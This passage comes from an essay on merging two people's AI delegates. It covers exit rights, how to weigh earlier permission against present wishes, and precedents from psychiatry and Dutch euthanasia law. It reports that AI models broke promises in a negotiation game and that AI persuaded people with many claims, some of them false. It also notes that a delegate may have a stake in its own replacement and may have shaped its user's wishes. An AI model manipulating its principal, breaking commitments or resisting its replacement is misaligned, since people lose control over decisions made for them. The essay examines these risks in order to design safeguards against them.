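With an even split, neither of them ever wants to leave, so the right to withdraw doesn't harm the merger. This answers much of Dai's worry. A merger can work with a right to withdraw as long as each principal always does at least as well inside it as outside. The right mainly limits how much they can bet on their disagreements.

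In the fourth row, Alice is free to leave, and Bob persuades her to stay by raising her share to 50. Jonathan Thomas and Tim Worrall modeled a similar arrangement for wages in 1988. Either side can walk away, and the wage stays the same until one side would do better to leave, then changes just enough to keep them. A joint agent could adjust weights by the same rule. In this example, that gives about the same expected value as the half-merger, and Alice never falls below 50. But the rule relies on both of them knowing what Alice would get on her own. If she can bluff about that, she can extract more, and Bob again faces the threats that made him want commitment.

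Exit charges allow the largest gains and the worst outcomes. Nobody seems to have tested them on merged agents. The nearest evidence comes from *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), in which pairs of identical AI models played a board game where each needed the other's coloured chips to reach a goal. Players could promise to pay for each other's moves. Without a contract, they broke 32 percent of these promises on average, with rates from 1 to 94 percent depending on the model. When software enforced a contract they had negotiated beforehand, and a player who couldn't deliver scored zero, the pairs earned 89 percent of the maximum, up from 77 percent.

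On unequal boards, where only one player needed help, the gains went to the weaker player, whose score rose by 68 percent. On boards where both players needed help, both reached the goal in 46 percent of games with a contract in ordinary language, 61 percent with no contract and 79 percent with an enforced one. The ordinary-language contracts did worse than none, apparently because the players relied on the vague agreement and stopped trading. The study covered six models in a simple game, mostly with one run per board, and no player could pay to leave. It supports precise terms and automatic enforcement for promises made minutes earlier. Wyse and colleagues doubt that precise contracts would do as well when people can't foresee every outcome, as is usual in a merger that lasts for years.

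A trial period deals with a different risk, that Alice has misjudged the joint agent. She could merge for six months with a fixed even split and no charge, and decide at the end. This would show her how the agent treats her ordinary requests, but it wouldn't help with a vote in the second year. A trial also has to be reversible, so her delegate should stay in storage with its credentials intact, and the joint agent should make no long-term commitments with her money.

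That is also a warning about deep mergers in general. Alice gets 50 by leaving only if she can still get what she had. If her delegate has gone, Bob's side knows her private limits and her savings are in assets she can't easily divide, leaving might bring her 25. She would then stay for 30 even without a charge in the contract, because the merger has imposed losses that deter her from leaving as a charge would, by an amount nobody agreed on. When Alice and Bob set a charge, they should subtract these losses from it. If the losses already exceed 20, there is no case for adding a charge.

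A partial merger keeps these losses small because she keeps her delegate. She might merge energy bills, deliveries and insurance, where buying together helps most, and leave out her savings and medical decisions. The table probably makes this option look slightly better than it is, since some gains may appear only when one agent sees everything. But she can leave at any time, and her own delegate can handle the withdrawal.

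Any design should treat stopping the joint agent and leaving it as separate acts. If the agent starts sending money to a stranger, Alice must be able to freeze it at once and without charge. A freeze gives her no assets or better terms, so she has less to gain from threatening one, and limiting it to a day or two would protect Bob from long delays. Leaving would be slower and would require notice, an account of work in progress and any charge they had agreed on.

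## When should present wishes override an earlier permission?

Alice can freeze or leave a merger only once it exists. Before the commit point, her delegate has to choose between using a permission she signed two years ago and doing what she wants now. She may refuse with a clear head, before or after Bob has spent money on the merger. She may refuse while she is ill, frightened or deceived, or she may say nothing. She may also want a merger she once ruled out. The table shows what each of the three positions most naturally implies in these cases.

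| Conflict | The earlier decision binds | Present wishes govern | Advance authority is limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent refusal, Bob has done nothing yet | Stop, unless she asked her delegate to ignore this kind of refusal | Stop | Stop |
| Competent refusal, Bob has spent money | Merge, or compensate him fully | Stop and pay his costs | Stop and pay his costs |
| Refusal while impaired or deceived | Merge | Stop, tell her the truth, ask again | Stop while there is doubt |
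| Silence | Merge | Merge if she would probably agree now | Merge if she provided for her absence |
| Wish to merge despite an earlier veto | Keep the veto | Merge | Merge if she is competent |

### Refusing with a clear head

If Alice is competent, knows the terms and refuses before Bob has done anything, the three positions nearly agree that the merger should stop. Even Dworkin, who defends earlier decisions, thought a competent person can change his mind after trying to bind himself. Only someone who gives full force to a self-binding clause would go ahead, and then only if the clause named this kind of refusal. Nobody else loses much if the merger stops at this point. Alice shouldn't have to give a reason, because a delegate allowed to reject bad reasons would in effect be making the decision for her.

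### What Bob can claim

Bob's spending changes what Alice owes him, but it doesn't make the merger any better for her. Suppose again that he has spent 30 and the merger would have brought him 100. If Alice had a binding contract with him, a court could consider three remedies. Reliance damages of 30 would put him where he was before he started. Expectation damages of 100, the usual measure for a broken contract in England and the United States, would put him where he would be if Alice had merged. The court could also order specific performance, requiring Alice to merge.

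There is a respectable economic argument for the 100. Expectation damages make a person who breaks a promise take account of what the other side loses. Suppose Alice learns something about Bob that means the merger would leave her 40 worse off, though together they would still gain 60. If she has to pay 30 to withdraw, she withdraws and that gain is lost. If she has to pay 100, she goes ahead.

But the 40 stands for having her savings run by an agent that also serves someone she has stopped trusting, and only she can put a number on that. Bob's 100 is his own delegate's forecast. It is fairer to charge someone who signed a form on her phone the 30, limited to costs that Bob can prove and that she could have expected when she signed. Two companies with lawyers could reasonably agree on more.

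Specific performance is harder to defend. Courts will order the seller of a house to hand it over, because every house is different and the buyer and seller need no further dealings, but they won't order a singer to perform. In *Lumley v Wagner* (1852), Johanna Wagner had promised to sing for three months at one London theatre and nowhere else, then accepted a better offer from another. The court wouldn't make her sing at the first theatre, but it barred her from singing at the second. A deep merger is more like the singer's contract than the sale of a house, since Alice would have to live with the joint agent for years. A court could fairly make her pay damages for refusing, but not order her to merge.

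The Wagner ruling also suggests a way to protect Bob's secrets. A court could bar Alice from using what her delegate learned about how little he would accept. She could also replace her delegate with a copy saved before the talks began, which would be impossible with a human agent. She would lose whatever else it had learned since then, and Bob would want proof that she had not kept a copy of the replaced version.

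### When nobody is sure she can decide

If it is unclear whether Alice has capacity, the psychiatric debate about Ulysses contracts is the closest guide. Some patients with borderline personality disorder, which causes rapid changes of emotion and impulses to self-harm, come to Swedish emergency units and ask doctors to detain them. They are competent when they ask, but fear that they will later give in to suicidal impulses if they are free to leave. Lundahl, Helgesson and Juth (2020), in *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder*, treat these requests as Ulysses contracts and examine five arguments for honouring them.

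Some people argue that brain processes deprive these patients of free will, but Lundahl and colleagues answer that the same would then be true of healthy people. Others say the patient is only being paternalistic towards herself, but a doctor will still have to overrule her later, when she is probably still competent. When people claim that she won't be competent, Lundahl and colleagues reply that such patients are usually very emotional in a crisis but can still reason.

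Lundahl and colleagues are also unpersuaded that the contract expresses the patient's authentic self. They doubt that anyone can reliably tell which of two conflicting desires is authentic, and suspect that people choose the one with better consequences and then call it authentic. They also find no evidence that admission protects these patients from suicide, although doctors may think detention is the safe choice in an emergency. Taking over a patient's decisions may also leave her less able to cope with the next crisis.

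They conclude that doctors shouldn't detain her if it is uncertain whether she has lost capacity or whether detention would help, even if she agreed to it in advance. They allow that a contract might be justified when the illness does remove capacity, as in mania.

Standing and Lawlor (2019) argue in *Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care* that such a contract should sometimes prevail even over a competent refusal. They focus on people who have relapsed before with illnesses such as bipolar disorder, schizophrenia or addiction. One example is Lucy, a professor of microbiology with schizophrenia, who stays well on medication. After a long healthy period she decides she no longer needs it and ends up living on the streets. They describe a stage between health and relapse, which they call spiralling, when a patient is already changing but may still pass a test of capacity.

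Standing and Lawlor argue that capacity comes in degrees, so a patient could be competent when she refuses treatment but less competent than when she signed a Ulysses contract. Doctors could compare the two levels, or require more capacity than usual before a refusal overrides the contract.

Comparing levels of competence would nearly always favour the earlier decision, because people can choose to sign when they are at their best. Almost anyone who refuses late at night, tired or upset, is less competent than when she signed. Standing and Lawlor avoid this problem by limiting their argument to people with a history of spiralling, which Alice doesn't have.

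Another of their arguments supports stopping the merger. They compare the doctor to someone who sees a man walking across a damaged bridge and can't call out to him. The onlooker may hold the man back only until it's clear whether he understands the danger. In psychiatry, treatment under the contract is the temporary interference, and a relapse may do permanent damage. With a deep merger, carrying out the earlier permission may be permanent, while a pause would last only a few days. Lundahl and colleagues' rule about doubt also supports stopping. The two papers' arguments would lead to different advice about a six-month coalition that Alice can easily leave, where ignoring a competent refusal by mistake would do her less harm.

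### A Dutch patient's written request

A pause won't help someone who will never regain capacity. Dutch courts faced this problem in a euthanasia case, where the stakes were far higher than in any merger.

A Dutch doctor who ends a patient's life on request commits no crime if, among other conditions, the request is voluntary and well considered and the patient's suffering is unbearable with no prospect of improvement. If the patient can no longer express her will, a request she wrote while competent can replace a spoken one.

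Wijsbek and Nys (2022), in *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia*, give the 74-year-old patient the pseudonym Mrs. Cornel. Her mother had spent twelve years in a nursing home with dementia. When Mrs. Cornel learned in 2012 that she had Alzheimer's disease, she wrote that she definitely didn't want to go into such a home. She asked to be given euthanasia once she could no longer live with her husband, while she was still fairly lucid. In January 2015 she changed this to whenever she thought the time was right. She never asked her family doctor to perform euthanasia, and in March 2016 she entered a nursing home.

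The patient roamed the corridors at night, banging on doors and looking for her husband, and she hit and bit the staff. About twenty times a day she said that she wanted to die. But when the geriatrician, Marinou Arends, asked whether she should help her die, the patient never said yes. Buijsen (2022), in *Mutatis mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands*, reports that she several times answered something like "not now" and added that things weren't that bad yet.

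The family, the treatment team and two independent doctors all supported euthanasia. In April 2016 Arends put a sedative in Mrs. Cornel's coffee without telling her. As Arends injected the drugs, Mrs. Cornel half rose, and her family held her down until Arends finished. Arends wrote in her report that the patient had resisted. Arends later said it could just as well have been a shock reaction, and an anaesthetist agreed that the movement was a reflex.

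The committee that reviews euthanasia cases accepted that Mrs. Cornel's suffering was unbearable. But it found the two versions of her request inconsistent, and thought Arends should have erred on the side of caution because death is irreversible. A disciplinary board reprimanded Arends, and an appeal board reduced the reprimand to a warning. In 2019 a criminal court acquitted her. *First prosecution of a Dutch doctor since the Euthanasia Act of 2002* (Asscher and van de Vathorst, 2019) explains that the judges read the request in light of Mrs. Cornel's conversations with her doctors and family, and saw no point in requiring confirmation from a patient who couldn't understand the question.

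The prosecutors didn't appeal, but the procurator general, a senior legal officer, brought the criminal and disciplinary cases to the Dutch Supreme Court only to clarify the law, so the outcome didn't affect the parties (Dutch Supreme Court, *Physician permitted to grant a written request for euthanasia*). In April 2020 the court upheld the reasoning behind the acquittal and set aside the disciplinary decision (Dutch Supreme Court, 2020). It held that a doctor may act on a written request that specifically covers advanced dementia, and may look beyond its wording to work out what the patient meant. The doctor should consult two independent colleagues and may sedate the patient beforehand if she might behave unpredictably. What the patient says or does can rule out euthanasia if it shows that her condition isn't the one she described.

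On this approach, Mrs. Cornel's words in the nursing home were evidence about her condition. According to Buijsen, once a patient can no longer form a will, the court doesn't automatically treat a contrary statement as withdrawing the request. He objects that the court relied entirely on twenty-year-old parliamentary papers and never mentioned human rights, such as the right to life. He concedes that its interpretation may be the best one, but says the court didn't show this. Arends had told the disciplinary board that she would have gone ahead even if her patient had said she didn't want it. The board considered this wrong in principle because people with dementia can still refuse euthanasia. Before the trial, 220 doctors declared in newspaper advertisements that they would never perform euthanasia on someone who was unaware of it.

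Wijsbek and Nys defend the ruling. They argue that by then Mrs. Cornel no longer had the mental ability to revise her values, so she hadn't changed her mind. She had also signed a clause accepting that a doctor might act on a request she would have changed her mind about if fully conscious. I think their strongest point is that her earlier wishes and her present suffering supported the same decision. *The problem of value change* accepts this point but warns that, as directives gain influence, doctors may neglect patients whose present interests differ from what they wrote. Asscher and van de Vathorst would accept that risk. They think a doctor morally should follow such a directive even if the patient isn't noticeably suffering, which Dutch law doesn't allow.

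Few doctors act on these directives. According to *No (true) right to die*, they did so for six people with advanced dementia in 2022, while 282 others with dementia received euthanasia when they were still competent to ask.

The ruling suggests that advance consent can authorize even an irreversible step, but only if the person's present condition supports it. For the woman with dementia, the equivalent of unbearable suffering might be a clear benefit to her life now, such as better care paid for by the merger. Terms that matched her document wouldn't be enough. Like the English courts, Wijsbek and Nys think it is worse to ignore a patient's refusal than to ignore her request. By analogy, leaving the woman's permission unused would wrong her less than merging despite her steady objections.

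Mrs. Cornel's wording matters too. She may have written "when I think the time is right" because a doctor had told her that the Dutch medical association expected patients to confirm their requests. The association changed its guidance within a year. A merger permission worded "when I decide" has the same defect, because it fails once whoever gave it can no longer decide.

### When Alice doesn't answer

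Nobody asked Mrs. Cornel on the morning she died whether she wanted to go ahead, so she didn't refuse. Arends thought asking would only distress her, but the disciplinary board thought Arends should have tried. A delegate that expects a refusal might be even more tempted not to ask.

Alice's silence can mean that she has read the notice and is content, that she never saw it, or that she can't reply, although someone who thinks the earlier decision binds would treat it as changing nothing. If she normally answers within a day, three days without a reply probably mean that something is wrong. Her delegate should try another way to reach her, and Carla could telephone the hospital. If they find that she can't answer, the permission applies only if Alice wrote it for that situation. A silence that the delegate caused should never count in favour of merging.

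### Lifting an old veto

Suppose Alice once wrote "never merge with my brother" but now asks her delegate to do it. If she is competent, she can withdraw the ban, just as an English patient can orally withdraw an advance refusal of treatment.

The case for enforcing an earlier veto on merging is strongest if the person wrote it for a state she knew she would be in. For example, a woman with bipolar disorder who gives money away when she is manic might write "no mergers during an episode". This is probably the best use of a Ulysses contract for mergers, because it keeps things as they are for only a few weeks, and she has been through such episodes before. If enforcing the veto turns out to be a mistake, she can merge when she is well.

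Late consent to a deep merger should meet a stricter standard than late refusal. European Union consumer law makes a similar distinction. People who buy goods online usually have fourteen days to change their minds, but nobody has to wait before declining to buy.

If the woman with dementia has been warm towards her brother for months, a veto on merging with him may lose its force. Her delegate would still need a permission that covered him to authorize the merger.

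### Wishes that an AI helped to form

If Alice moves from "never" to "please" after weeks of conversation with her delegate, the delegate may have persuaded her. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how persuasive AI can be in four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations.

In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The best could win £1,000.

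Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, the debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. It beat the canvassers by 5.9 points. After about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, 43 of the debaters were still 4.1 points behind it. But when the researchers made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as a debater, its lead disappeared. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Persuasion rose with the number of claims, even inaccurate ones, and people mostly couldn't tell which were false.

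In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

These effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted people again in September 2026. Among the 2,782 people who rated the policies again, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

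The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers about public policy or a £1 gift. A delegate would know Alice well and talk to her every day about her own money. Nobody has tested whether repeated conversations sustain the effect, and Hackenburg and colleagues name this as a question for further work.

Persuasion could equally have shaped the earlier permission. Alice may have signed it after half an hour with a delegate that recommended merging. If her enthusiasm then faded as these opinions did, she has returned tonight to her ordinary view, and the permission reflected a temporary one. AI influence therefore makes it important to find out which wish has lasted without someone arguing for it, but it isn't a general reason to prefer the earlier or the later one.

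Not all influence is manipulation, since Alice may change her mind because she learned something true. The philosopher John Christman proposed, roughly, that a desire is a person's own if she wouldn't reject it on learning how she came to have it. To apply this test, someone could show Alice what her delegate told her about the merger, point out any claims that turned out to be false, and disclose any fee the delegate's maker would earn. Restricting the delegate to short, slow messages would protect her less than one might expect, since the restricted AI was still as persuasive as the coached debaters.

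### Who should judge, and how long to wait

The delegate knows Alice best, but it has a conflict of interest over its own replacement and may have helped form the wishes it would be judging. It should therefore be able to stop a merger but never to decide that Alice's refusal doesn't count.

Carla has no stake in the merger, but Alice needs to tell her what her job is. Mrs. Cornel authorized her husband and daughter to make sure doctors took her written request seriously, and her husband told Arends about it. Alice may prefer someone who will represent her present wishes rather than her earlier permission.

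A clinician can assess Alice's capacity but has no special knowledge of weights or merger partners, and may be biased. Lundahl and colleagues point out that if a suicidal patient harms herself after leaving, the authorities will question the doctor who didn't detain her, so detention may protect the doctor more than the patient. A doctor whom Bob pays to assess Alice would also be biased.

Courts are independent but slow, and they don't always agree with other official bodies. Five bodies considered Mrs. Cornel's case over four years, all ruling after her death, and they disagreed about whether her request was clear enough. Experts disagree too. In *Seeking consensus on dilemmas related to euthanasia in dementia* (de Boer, Coers and colleagues, 2025), thirty specialists in medicine, ethics and law considered eleven statements and reached consensus on seven after three rounds. A judge could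 at least rule on a merger before it happened.

Most refusals can be settled without a judge if Alice only has to repeat hers two days later. The delegate shouldn't argue with her during that pause, and Carla should be the one to ask whether she still refuses. If nobody can reach Alice after two days, her first refusal should stand. If she refuses, relents and refuses again, she could pay for the further delay, so that she can't use pauses to wear Bob down.

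The woman with dementia may not remember refusing, so her answer counts if it is the same on different days and to different people. The question should also be concrete. Mrs. Cornel often said that she wanted to die, but never agreed when Arends asked whether to help her die.

### An order of tests

No court or author has proposed tests for this exact decision. The order below combines the arguments above and applies to a deep merger that hasn't reached its commit point.

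1. **Does the permission cover this merger?** It must still be in force and must fit the partner, the terms and the circumstances. If it doesn't, or if Alice has vetoed the merger, only a new and competent yes will do. To lift a veto, she should repeat that yes after a month in which her delegate hasn't raised the subject.
2. **Has she objected since she signed?** Any objection, however informal, stops the merger until someone other than the delegate has asked her about it.
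3. **Can she decide now?** If she can, her answer governs, and a refusal is final once she repeats it. If her capacity is in doubt, a refusal counts and an agreement doesn't. Silence counts as inability only after people have tried to reach her in more than one way.
4. **Did deception or pressure produce her answer?** Someone independent should correct what is false, show her who gained by it and ask again. Whatever she then decides, knowing this, stands.
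5. **If she can't decide, does she steadily oppose it?** Months of consistent words or behaviour should stop the merger, but one bad afternoon shouldn't.
6. **If she can't decide and doesn't steadily oppose it, would it clearly help her now?** Two people with no stake in the merger should agree that it would, and at least one of them should know her well.
7. **What does she owe Bob?** This comes last because a debt to him can't reverse the earlier answers. She should pay the reasonable costs that she knew he would run up, or nothing if she refused because he had deceived her.
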